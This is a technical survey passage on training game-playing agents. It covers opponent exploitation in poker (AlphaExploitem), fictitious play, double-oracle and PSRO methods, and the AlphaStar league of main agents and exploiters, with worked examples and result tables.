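Libratus used what it had learned about its opponents only to improve its own equilibrium. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) instead trains an agent to adapt to whoever it is playing. The agent builds on AlphaHoldem, a self-play program that uses only the current hand. It adds a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, that processes the record of all previous hands against the same opponent. One part condenses each hand into a list of numbers, and another combines these into a summary of the session. The agent chooses its action based on this summary, its cards and the betting so far.

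The agent trained against three groups of opponents:

- a league, here a small pool of the strongest past copies of the agent;
- hand-made flawed players, such as a "maniac" that raises 95% of the time and a "calling station" that always calls;
- a wider selection of the agent's own past versions, which also adapt to their opponents and may have flaws that nobody thought to design.

In Leduc poker, Murgoci and colleagues tested the agent on the eight flawed players from training and on twelve new ones. They also tested it with the record of earlier hands hidden. The table gives winnings in big blinds per hand. The last row averages the highest possible winnings against each opponent.

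| Policy | Eight training opponents | Twelve new opponents |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| AlphaExploitem, earlier hands hidden | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Equilibrium | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Best response to each opponent | 1.53 | 1.92 |

An AlphaHoldem-style agent that trained only in the league won about 0.5 against the training opponents, less than half as much as AlphaExploitem. In Kuhn poker, it won 0.03 and AlphaExploitem won 0.38. Without the record of the opponent's earlier hands, AlphaExploitem did no better than equilibrium play against new opponents in Leduc, so its advantage there came from using that record.

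The agent won slightly more from the new opponents than from the training opponents, but the new ones were easier to exploit. It collected about 60% of the available winnings from them, compared with 72% from the training opponents. The new opponents were variations on the training styles, such as a maniac that raises 75% of the time, so they are a mild test of how well the agent handles unfamiliar play.

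AlphaExploitem lost slightly to the equilibrium policy, as did the league-only agent, and the gap shrank as training went on. The agent's worst-case loss is unknown, because Murgoci and colleagues did not measure its exploitability and an equilibrium opponent doesn't adapt to exploit weaknesses. All but one of the test opponents had fixed policies, and the exception, in Kuhn poker, switched between two styles every 50 hands regardless of what the agent did. The obvious missing test is an opponent like Li and Huang's, which shows a false weakness and then punishes the agent for exploiting it. Training against its own past versions may have exposed AlphaExploitem to some play of this kind, but nothing limits how far it departs from equilibrium when it misreads an opponent.

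### How professionals combine the two styles

Human players face the same choice but cannot compute their own exploitability. The usual advice is to learn equilibrium play as a default and depart from it when there is good evidence about an opponent. PokerNews' *What Is GTO Poker?* (2026), which summarizes a video by the training-software company GTO Wizard, gives typical adjustments, such as bluffing more against someone who folds too often. It warns that an adjustment is profitable only if the player's read is correct, and that the player becomes vulnerable if the read is wrong or the opponent changes strategy.

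GTO Wizard separates pure mistakes, where the action itself is wrong, from mixing mistakes, where the player chooses among acceptable actions with the wrong frequencies. A big blind who re-raises only with a pair of aces and just calls with kings and queens is making a pure mistake. This loses money even if nobody adjusts, because kings and queens would earn more from a re-raise. Bluffing too often on the river is a mixing mistake. It costs nothing against a player who keeps calling half the time, so the opponent has to call more often to profit from it, and takes on risk by doing so.

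Serious players work out their adjustments with large hand databases and "node locking". They fix the opponent's behaviour at one decision in a solver, a program that computes equilibrium policies, and re-solve the rest of the game. This amounts to a data-biased response with complete confidence at the locked decision and none elsewhere, so it has the weakness Johanson and Bowling found when they trusted their model after a single observation. If a player enters a frequency estimated from a few dozen hands, the solver treats it as certain and may recommend a response that doesn't suit the real opponent.

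## Training against a growing population of opponents

When Gleave and colleagues retrained their humanoid runner against a new blocker, the runner forgot how to play against the original one. The same can happen in self-play, where the learner plays only its latest version and can lose the ability to beat earlier ones. The usual remedy is to keep the earlier versions as training opponents.

### Why self-play can go round in circles

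Playing the latest copy does have an advantage, because the copy is always about as strong as the learner. Against a much weaker opponent, a learner soon wins almost every game, and small changes to its policy no longer affect the results, so it has little to learn from.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the results among agents in a two-player zero-sum game split into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, a single rating per agent predicts who wins, so self-play works. In the cyclic part, each agent's wins against some opponents balance its losses to others, and self-play can cycle through strategies without improving, as it does in rock-paper-scissors.

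Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, give a simple example. One player picks a number $x$ and wants the product $xy$ to be large, while the other picks $y$ and wants it to be small. At the equilibrium both numbers are 0. Suppose each player repeatedly nudges its own number in whichever direction helps against the other's current number. While $x$ is positive, $y$ falls until it is negative. A negative $y$ then pulls $x$ below zero, which makes $y$ rise again, and so on. With a step size of $\eta$, the squared distance from the equilibrium after one step is

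$$(x + \eta y)^2 + (y - \eta x)^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x^2 + y^2),$$

so the players circle the equilibrium and drift slightly further from it at every step. Each time $x$ changes sign, the second player has to relearn a reply that it already knew.

Training against old opponents breaks the cycle because a learner loses games if it forgets how to beat them. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that still plays against its old rock version starts losing those games as soon as it switches to scissors. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) recount in *Policy Space Response Oracles* that researchers who evolved competing populations of programs ran into the same problem, and that some kept archives of past opponents.

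### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed the simplest method of this kind, fictitious play, in 1951. In every round, each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action so far and plays a best response to those frequencies. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact sequence of play in rock-paper-scissors when both players start with rock and break ties the same way. Both play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. The runs get longer because each new round changes the frequencies less.

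| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 25 | 8 | 12 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 |

The average over all rounds approaches the uniform policy, but the choice in any single round is always one predictable action, with an exploitability of 1 in round 900 just as in round 1. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average converges to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. The result does not extend to other games. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* describes a variant of rock-paper-scissors, found by Lloyd Shapley in 1964, that is not zero-sum and in which fictitious play never converges.

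A developer therefore has to deploy the average, which means storing the past policies or training a network to imitate their mixture. Neural fictitious self-play, a version of the method for large games, trains such a network.

Convergence can also be slow. In rock-paper-scissors, exploitability after $t$ rounds is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play is at least this fast in every zero-sum game. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) gives slower cases, but they rely on choosing how to break ties at each step. Wang then built a ten-action game with no ties after the opening move, in which exploitability shrinks like $t^{-1/3}$. The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that playing one undoes progress in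 the others.

*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) proves that there is no limit to how slowly fictitious play can converge. For every whole number $k \ge 2$, it constructs a game in which exploitability shrinks like $t^{-1/k}$, and a computer has checked the proof. Reducing exploitability tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many rounds in the paper's 20-action game and about 100 million times as many in its 76-action game. These games are artificial, but they show that a proof of convergence alone is little help in predicting what a realistic amount of training achieves.

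### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives every past round equal weight, including the poor early ones. The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, instead chooses the weights by solving a small game among the strategies found so far. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to large games by learning the best responses. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), is a loop:

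1. Start with one policy for each player, such as random play.
2. Play every policy in the population against every opposing policy, and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Solve the table. In double oracle, this means finding an equilibrium of the game in which each player may only choose among the policies in its population. The result is a mixture, which gives each policy a probability.
4. Freeze the mixture and train a best response to it. In each training game, the opponent is one policy drawn from the mixture.
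5. Add the new policy to the population and return to step 2. Stop when neither player's best response improves on what the mixture already earns.

Several other methods use the same loop but change step 3. If the latest policy gets all the weight, the loop becomes iterated best response, which can cycle as self-play does. If all past policies get equal weight, it becomes fictitious play. AlphaStar's league gives more weight to past opponents that beat the learner more often.

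In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock, double oracle runs as follows.

| Round | Population | Mixture | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing gains | 0 |

In round 2, the table contains only rock and paper. Paper beats rock, so the solver gives paper all the weight. The agent now loses every game to scissors instead of paper, so adding paper has not made it less exploitable. It becomes unexploitable only when the population also includes scissors.

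The table doesn't show this because no policy in the population beats paper in round 2. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that results between rock and paper alone cannot show whether rock is simply the worse choice or part of a cycle with a missing member. A population can therefore contain almost every strategy it needs and look unbeatable in its own matches, yet still be fully exploitable.

### What the guarantee requires

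With exact best responses, double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player zero-sum game. Each round either adds a deterministic policy that the population lacked or ends the loop at an equilibrium. The game has finitely many deterministic policies, so the loop must end. But this argument does not rule out the population growing to include all of them.

In rock-paper-scissors, the population needs all three strategies because the equilibrium uses all three. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) shows that the population can become huge even when the equilibrium is a single strategy. In the paper's game, both players name a number and the higher one wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The equilibrium is for both to name the highest number allowed. The best response to 0 is 1, the best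 response to 1 is 2, and so on, so a population that starts with 0 grows by one number per round. If players spell out a 20-digit binary number, one digit per turn, they have about a million numbers to choose from, so the loop needs about a million rounds. Until the last round, the agent loses 2 points to its best response, the most anyone can lose in this game.

Zhang and Sandholm add that in practice, tens or hundreds of rounds have been enough for strong play, even in games far too large to enumerate. However, an agent that plays well in matches can still be highly exploitable.

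Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that no rule for choosing the mixture from the population's own payoffs can remove the problem. For any such rule, they construct games in which the loop either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. A rule with access to the full game's payoffs could solve some of these games in a few rounds. The information that would speed up the loop is about strategies outside the population, which is also where exploiters come from.

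The guarantee also covers only games between two players with opposed interests. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that it does not hold for PSRO in other games.

### What changes when the responses are learned

PSRO trains its best responses by reinforcement learning, which may miss an exploit. If the learner fails to find scissors in round 2 of rock-paper-scissors, the loop stops with an agent that always plays paper and an estimated exploitability of 0, when the true value is 1. Bighashdel and colleagues note that PSRO still converges eventually if every search has some chance of finding an improvement when one exists, so one failed search is a reason to try again.

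The search for the cyclic adversary that beat KataGo took 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training, so a hundred rounds at that rate would take 14 times as much compute as training KataGo. Filling the table takes further compute. If each player has $K$ policies, adding one to each side creates $2K + 1$ new pairings. In *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) played 3,000 games per pairing in Leduc poker. At that rate, a population of 100 policies per player would need 30 million games to fill the table. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these games as the part of the method that takes the most compute.

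Researchers have found several ways to save computation. In *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021) train each new policy against only the opponent's newest policy and reuse what was learned in earlier rounds about the older ones. This greatly reduced the amount of training play, and the solutions were at least as good. NeuPL represents the whole population with one neural network, so a new policy doesn't have to relearn the basics of the game.

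Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO with neural fictitious self-play in Leduc poker. PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first, then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. They suggest that the difference comes from how the methods randomize. PSRO draws one whole policy at the start of a hand and follows it to the end, whereas neural fictitious self-play learns action probabilities for each situation, which matters late in a poker hand. PSRO won more from weak fixed opponents, as one would expect of policies trained to exploit others.

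The same study tested whether training against a population prepares agents for opponents they have never met. In laser tag, pairs of policies that had trained together scored 20.2 points per game on the largest map. When Lanctot and colleagues paired policies from separate runs of the same experiment, the score fell to 5.7 because each policy had adapted to one partner. A parallel version of PSRO scored 18.7 with its own partners and 15.9 with partners from other runs. These results are good evidence that variety in training helps with unfamiliar opponents, but none of these opponents had trained to exploit the policy they met.

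### Keeping exploitability from rising between rounds

Exploitability can increase as the population grows. McAleer and colleagues give an example with three strategies. Strategy 2 beats strategy 1 by 1 point, strategy 3 beats strategy 2 by 2 points, and strategies 1 and 3 tie. If double oracle starts from strategy 1, it adds strategy 2 and moves all the weight to it, which doubles the exploitability. In a nine-strategy version, exploitability rose in every round except the last. This matters because developers of agents for large games always stop the loop early.

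Their remedy, Anytime PSRO, changes how step 3 chooses the mixture. Each player gets the mixture of its own policies $\Pi_i$ that does best when the opponent may play anything in the full game:

$$\max_{\sigma \in \Delta(\Pi_i)} \; \min_{\pi_{-i}} \; u_i(\sigma, \pi_{-i}),$$

where $\Delta(\Pi_i)$ is the set of all such mixtures. Adding a policy cannot make this value worse, because the old mixture is still available. In rock-paper-scissors with rock and paper in the population, the best mixture plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds. It loses 1/3 per game to paper or scissors, whereas the ordinary mixture, all paper, loses 1 to scissors.

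| Round | Rock-paper-scissors, double oracle | Rock-paper-scissors, anytime version | Three-strategy game, double oracle | Three-strategy game, anytime version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method still has to add the missing strategy to the population before it can finish. In round 2 of rock-paper-scissors, paper and scissors are equally good responses to the mixture. If the search returns paper, which the population already contains, exploitability stays at 1/3. The exact algorithm therefore requires a response that is not already in the population. McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to ensure with learned responses, and suggest rewarding the learner for novelty.

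In large games, nobody can compute the minimum over all opponents, so Anytime PSRO keeps training a single opponent while it adjusts the mixture against that opponent. The guarantee then holds only to the extent that this opponent is close to a true best response. If the opponent never learns to play scissors, the mixture shifts to all paper, just as in ordinary PSRO. Anytime PSRO had lower exploitability than PSRO in the bidding game Goofspiel. In Leduc poker with neural networks, the two did about equally well, but Anytime PSRO's exploitability fluctuated much less.

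### Rewarding diversity and measuring the population

Other methods make the population more varied in order to find missing strategies sooner. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed training each policy in the equilibrium mixture only against the opponents it already beats or ties. Policies then specialize in their strengths instead of all repairing the same weakness. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide limited forces among several battlefields, this produced stronger populations than ordinary PSRO, and both did far better than self-play.

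Diversity helps only if it adds strategies that matter, since an agent can differ from the others just by losing in a new way. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore count only differences that affect results. Even that may not be enough, because many diversity measures have no clear connection to how close the population is to an equilibrium, according to a later group cited by Bighashdel and colleagues. That group designed PSD-PSRO, which rewards each new policy for differing from the existing ones in a way meant to provide that connection.

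Zhang and colleagues define population exploitability as the lowest exploitability that any mixture of a population's members can achieve, the same quantity that Anytime PSRO tries to minimize in step 3. Their method, Global PSRO, also uses it to decide which policy to add. Each round, it trains responses to several mixtures, estimates how exploitable the population would be with each response added, and keeps the response with the lowest estimate. It also keeps the opponent it trained to make that estimate.

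They compared the methods on 13-card Goofspiel, giving each the same number of training steps. The table shows estimated population exploitability early and late in training.

| Method | After 19 million steps | After 154 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO, equilibrium mixture | 0.579 | 0.193 |
| PSRO, equal weights | 0.500 | 0.230 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.191 |
| PSD-PSRO, equilibrium mixture | 0.670 | 0.211 |
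| PSD-PSRO, equal weights | 0.554 | 0.149 |
| NeuPL, equilibrium mixture | 0.337 | 0.142 |
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.046 |

Anytime PSRO was ahead of ordinary PSRO early on, but the two finished level, so it helps most when training has to stop early. Rewarding diversity helped when all past policies had equal weight, but not when they were weighted by the equilibrium mixture. Global PSRO ended with less than a third of the exploitability of any other method in the table. It had no such advantage in Kuhn poker, where a few policies already represent the whole game well.

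These figures come from trained opponents, so they may be too low. The comparison between methods is more reliable, because Zhang and colleagues used the same large training budget to evaluate every population. They also found that Global PSRO did much worse when it picked a candidate at random, or trained only one per round, than when it trained several and chose by estimated exploitability.

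## The AlphaStar league

In 2019 AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, reached Grandmaster level, a rank for the top 200 players in each region. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a league of twelve agents training at once. Three had to become good all-round players, and the other nine trained to beat either those three or the league as a whole.

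### Why StarCraft strategies beat one another in circles

Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources to make buildings, soldiers and aircraft. A player who loses every building loses the game. Games are played in real time, last about ten minutes and take thousands of actions, with roughly $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step. Players see only what is near their own units, so they must scout to learn what their opponent is building. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies.

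Every unit is strong against some units and weak against others. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of the Grandmaster result, compares three Protoss units to rock, paper and scissors. Immortals beat Stalkers, Void Rays beat Immortals because Immortals cannot shoot air units, and Stalkers can shoot down Void Rays. Timing creates another cycle. A very early attack beats a player who has spent everything on workers but fails against one who has prepared a defence, and the defender then falls behind a player who spent the money on workers.

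StarCraft II players commit to an army before they have seen much of the opponent's, so a predictable strategy is exploitable, as in rock-paper-scissors. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) calls the game highly non-transitive, unlike chess, shogi and Go.

Self-play also has trouble finding the missing strategy in such a circle. Suppose a learner has mastered ground units. If it starts building aircraft without knowing how to use them, it loses more games, so training pushes it back to ground units. Vinyals and colleagues think random exploration is highly unlikely to find the thousands of steps needed to build aircraft and then fight well with them.

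### Starting from human games

Every agent in the league therefore started from a network trained to imitate human players. DeepMind trained one network per race on 971,000 games by players in the top 22%, and then on 16,000 games won by much stronger players. These imitation agents could build every unit in the game, and their play varied a lot from one game to the next.

Each agent then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Two additions kept the agents close to human play. Agents received a penalty when their action probabilities differed from those of the imitation agent. In some games, the main agents also received a summary of the strategy from a randomly chosen human game and an extra reward for following it. The summary listed the first 20 buildings and units the human had made, and the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared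 during the game. The main agents therefore kept practising many openings, including some they would have dropped if only winning had counted.

### Main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters

For each race, the league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. Frozen copies of these agents, which Vinyals and colleagues call players, joined the league from time to time as permanent opponents. The three types of agent differed in which opponents they trained against, when they were copied, and whether they were then reset to the imitation agent.

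| Type | Opponents | Copied into the league | After copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents (3) | 35% self-play, 50% any past player, 15% forgotten opponents and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Continue training |
| Main exploiters (3) | The current main agents | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Always start again |
| League exploiters (6) | Any past player | On beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | Start again with probability 25% |

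Self-play here includes games between main agents of different races. Forgotten opponents are old copies of main agents that the learner can no longer beat. If there are no forgotten opponents or strong past exploiters, the 15% of games meant for them goes to self-play. Each agent trained at about 50,000 steps per second, so 2 billion steps took about 11 hours.

Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents, much as Wang and colleagues' adversary did with KataGo, but the main agents keep learning. When a main exploiter finds a winning trick, a frozen copy of the exploiter joins the league. The main agents then play against that copy in training and lose games until they learn to counter the trick. If they later forget how, they start losing to the copy again.

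League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. No agent trains specifically against them, so a league exploiter can succeed with a strategy that has obvious weaknesses.

Resetting exploiters to the imitation agent keeps them varied, because that agent can play a wide range of human strategies. An exploiter that kept its old weights would start each search from the last exploit it found. But a newly reset exploiter is far weaker than its targets, so AlphaStar's league uses a curriculum, as Wang and colleagues did in Go. While a main exploiter wins fewer than 20% of its games, it plays half of them against past copies of the main agents, favouring those near its own level.

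Training ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. The twelve agents each used 32 of Google's specialized AI chips, for a total of 384. Three quarters of those chips trained agents that would never play a human.

### Prioritized fictitious self-play

Fictitious self-play, which draws all past players with equal probability, wastes many games on opponents that the learner already beats almost every time. Vinyals and colleagues replaced it with prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP). Agent $A$ meets the frozen player $B$ with probability

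$$\frac{f(P[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(P[A \text{ beats } C])},$$

where the sum runs over all the players that $A$ could meet. The function $f$ turns a win rate $x$ into a weight, and the league uses two versions:

$$f_{\text{hard}}(x) = (1-x)^p, \qquad f_{\text{var}}(x) = x(1-x).$$

The first formula, which is the default, favours the opponents that beat the learner most often, and a larger $p$ strengthens this preference. The second favours opponents close to the learner's own level, and main exploiters and struggling main agents use it. Suppose the learner beats three possible opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. With $p = 2$, the first formula gives them weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, which add up to 0.90. Dividing each weight by 0.90 gives the probabilities in the third row.

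| Rule | Opponent beaten 90% of the time | 50% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| $(1-x)^p$ with $p = 1$ | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| $(1-x)^p$ with $p = 2$ | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| $x(1-x)$ | 18% | 50% | 32% |

The rule for choosing opponents determines whether the learner is trained to counter a rare exploit. Imagine a league of 100 players in which the learner wins 90% of its games against 99 of them and 10% against one exploiter. Suppose a change to its policy would raise its win rate against the exploiter to 60% but lower its win rate against everyone else by one percentage point. If all opponents are equally likely, the average win rate falls from 89.2% to 88.7%, so training discourages the change. If opponents are instead weighted by $(1-x)^2$, where $x$ is the learner's win rate against them, the exploiter accounts for 45% of games. With those proportions held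 fixed, the change raises the average win rate from 54% to 76%.

The other formula, $x(1-x)$, gives an opponent that the learner beats 10% of the time the same weight as one it beats 90% of the time, so the exploiter in this league would get only 1% of games. Vinyals and colleagues describe the default rule as an approximation to maximizing the worst result against any player in the league, whereas equal weights maximize the average result. The worst result covers only opponents that have joined the league. The proof that fictitious play converges to equilibrium assumes equal weights, so it does not apply to PFSP.

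The weights depend on current win rates, which change as the agents learn. A central program therefore keeps a table of results among all the players and schedules extra matches to keep it up to date. Without these matches, a player that the learner once beat every time would keep a weight of zero even if the learner had since forgotten how to beat it.

### What each part of the league contributed

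Vinyals and colleagues tested the design in a simplified setting, with only Protoss against Protoss games on a single map and training stopped at 10 billion steps. By default, the league contained only main agents, which split their games evenly between self-play and PFSP. Each Elo rating comes from 11,000 games against a fixed set of test opponents. On this scale, a bot that does nothing is rated 0 and the game's built-in "elite" bot is rated 603.

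The first comparison varied only how the main agents chose opponents. The last column shows the learner's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

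Pure self-play came within 21 Elo points of the best rating, but its lowest win rate against past versions averaged below 50%, so some past version typically beat the learner more often than not. Elo alone therefore shows little of the benefit of keeping old opponents. Training only on past versions prevented most of this forgetting but produced much weaker players. Mixing the two kept the strength of self-play without the forgetting.

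The other comparison added exploiters to the league.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, compares two groups of players. Let $P$ be the table of win rates of every player in league $A$ against every player in league $B$. Each side chooses a mixture of its own players, and $(\mathbf p, \mathbf q)$ is an equilibrium of that game. The relative population performance of $A$ against $B$ is then

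$$\mathbf p^{\top} P\, \mathbf q,$$

the win rate of $A$'s mixture against $B$'s. League $A$ has a mixture that wins at least this often against every mixture of $B$'s players, as *NeuPL* (2022) explains, and 50% means that the leagues are equal.

Suppose league $B$ contains all three actions in rock-paper-scissors, and a tie counts as half a win. Against $B$, a league with only rock scores 0%, because $B$ always plays paper. A league with rock and paper scores 33% by playing paper two thirds of the time, and a league with all three actions scores 50%. By this measure, a league improves when it gains a strategy that covers a weakness in the others, even if that strategy is no stronger on its own.

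Vinyals and colleagues do not say which opposing league they used to calculate the figures of 6%, 35% and 62%, so the increase is more informative than the levels. The increase may still overstate how much the main agents improved, and a human opponent would face only a main agent. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that adding players to a population never lowers its score against a fixed opposing population. Exploiters count as players, so some of the rise from 6% to 62% may come from their own play.

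The Elo figures are better evidence on this point because they rate the main agents alone. The gain of 284 points is larger than the 185-point gap between the game's "very easy" and "elite" bots. However, the test opponents included 20 early league exploiters from the full training run, which somewhat favours agents that had trained against similar opponents. Each exploiter type also added agents that needed their own training, so a league of only main agents given the same total computation might have achieved part of the gain.

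### Signs that the main agents became more robust

In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues tested the main agents against 17 strategies that they had kept out of training. They had trained an agent for each strategy, without using exploiters, and picked the strategies by hand. One was a cannon rush, which attacks early by building defensive cannons near the enemy base, and another produced aircraft early. The share of these strategies that the main agents beat in more than 80 of 160 games rose steadily over the 44 days. (The caption of the chart has the validation agents beating the main agents, but its axis label and the article's text both have the main agents winning.)

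This is good evidence that the main agents learned to handle kinds of play they had not specifically trained against. But the 17 agents followed human strategies and had not trained to beat AlphaStar, so they are closer to a varied set of ordinary opponents than to a best response.

Vinyals and colleagues also point out that the main exploiters' performance fell during training, and conclude that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. That may be right, but their chart shows each exploiter's rating against the whole league. A specialist can rate poorly against other opponents and still beat its target, as the cyclic adversary does in Go. The win rate of each new main exploiter against the main agents at that point in training would be a more direct measure.

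If the main exploiters' win rate against the main agents fell, it could mean that the main agents had fewer weaknesses or that the exploiters had too little time to find them. Each main exploiter restarted from the imitation agent after at most 4 billion steps, or about 22 hours. The main agents were far stronger in the last weeks of training than at first, so an exploiter may have restarted before finding a weakness that longer training would have revealed.

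To look for cycles, Vinyals and colleagues used about 130 million games between agents to work out which agents beat which others. At each point in training, the equilibrium mixture of all the players gave most of its weight to recent ones. One main-agent copy, for example, entered the mixture when it joined the league on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents had overtaken it. If the league had been cycling, old players would have kept returning to the mixture.

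The league contained many cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 of these cycles involved at least one exploiter, and about 200 involved only main agents. These counts exaggerate the contrast, because most players in the league came from exploiters. A league of 888 players contains about 116 million groups of three. If a quarter of the players were copies of main agents, fewer than 2 million of those groups would consist only of main agents. Roughly one in 9,000 of the groups with only main agents would then be a cycle, compared with one in 40 of the groups that include an exploiter, which is still a difference of more than 200 times.

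The main agents' results are what Czarnecki and colleagues would predict for players trying to play well in general. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) analyses the 888 × 888 table of results and also broadly supports their spinning-top hypothesis. Yet the table contains millions of cycles, because the pool includes players that trained to beat particular opponents. Cycles were rare among the main agents, which means that they did not forget their own earlier opponents, but this is not evidence of how they would fare against an exploiter that never joined the league.

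### Results against human players

DeepMind entered AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official online service, which matches players by a rating similar to Elo. DeepMind limited the program's action rate and had it view the map through a movable camera, as human players do. A professional player on the team approved these conditions.

| Race | Rating after imitation only | Rating after 44 days | Final record |
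|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 25 wins in 30 games |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 18 wins in 30 games |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 18 wins in 30 games |

The final ratings were higher than those of 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. For comparison, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, the professional on the team, had an average rating of 6,336.

The opponents had agreed to take part but did not know when they were playing AlphaStar. DeepMind cut the mid-training evaluation short because players had identified the account, and it spread the final games over several accounts. Vinyals and colleagues chose these conditions to get a stable estimate of strength, and they write that the games "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". An opponent who meets an unknown player once cannot study its habits. Kellin Pelrine, by contrast,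 studied the cyclic adversary's games before he beat Go programs.

An earlier version of AlphaStar had already lost to a human who found a weakness. In December 2018 it beat Wünsch 5–0, and then beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the strongest Protoss players in the world, by the same score. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement of these matches, describes a league that had trained for 14 days, playing only Protoss on one map. This version saw all the visible parts of the map at once. DeepMind drew a different agent from the league's equilibrium mixture for each game, so the professionals could learn about AlphaStar in general but could not use what they learned about a particular agent in a second game against it.

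In January 2019 MaNa played one more game live against a new prototype that had to move a camera, and won. A Team Liquid report, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), credits his win to careful scouting and a large army of Immortals, which overpowered the agent's Stalkers. Commenters on the report also said the agent struggled to respond when MaNa landed Immortals in its base from a transport.

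*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) offers three explanations for the loss. The agent may have struggled with the camera, seven days of training may have been too few, or all of AlphaStar's agents may have had weaknesses that a good player could find within a few games. Korzekwa leans towards the first two. The agents that beat Wünsch had trained for about as long as the prototype, and they lost 94% of their games against the later agents that beat MaNa. The third explanation matters most for exploitability, and a single game cannot rule it out.

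Korzekwa also looked at recordings of games from the summer of 2019 in which Battle.net players believed they had faced AlphaStar. The suspected program sometimes walled itself into its base with its own buildings, crowded its units into a dangerous bottleneck, or stuck with a failing plan. Korzekwa considers these flaws similar to the one MaNa had exploited. The identification relies on the players' guesses, and the games may predate the final version. But the program in these games had the camera and tighter speed limits, and the suspected accounts reached Grandmaster rank, so a high rating did not rule out such weaknesses. After the final version came out, MaNa said that he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses".

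### How much depended on human data

DeepMind tested the contribution of human games in the same simplified setting as the league comparisons.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| With the penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| With rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

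Without human data, the agent ended up weaker than the game's "very easy" bot, which scored 418. Reinforcement learning on top of imitation added only 84 points. The penalty and strategy rewards that kept the agents close to human play added another 520, nearly twice as much as both types of exploiter together. According to DeepMind's October announcement, even with strong self-play and a diverse league, there would be almost no chance of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge.

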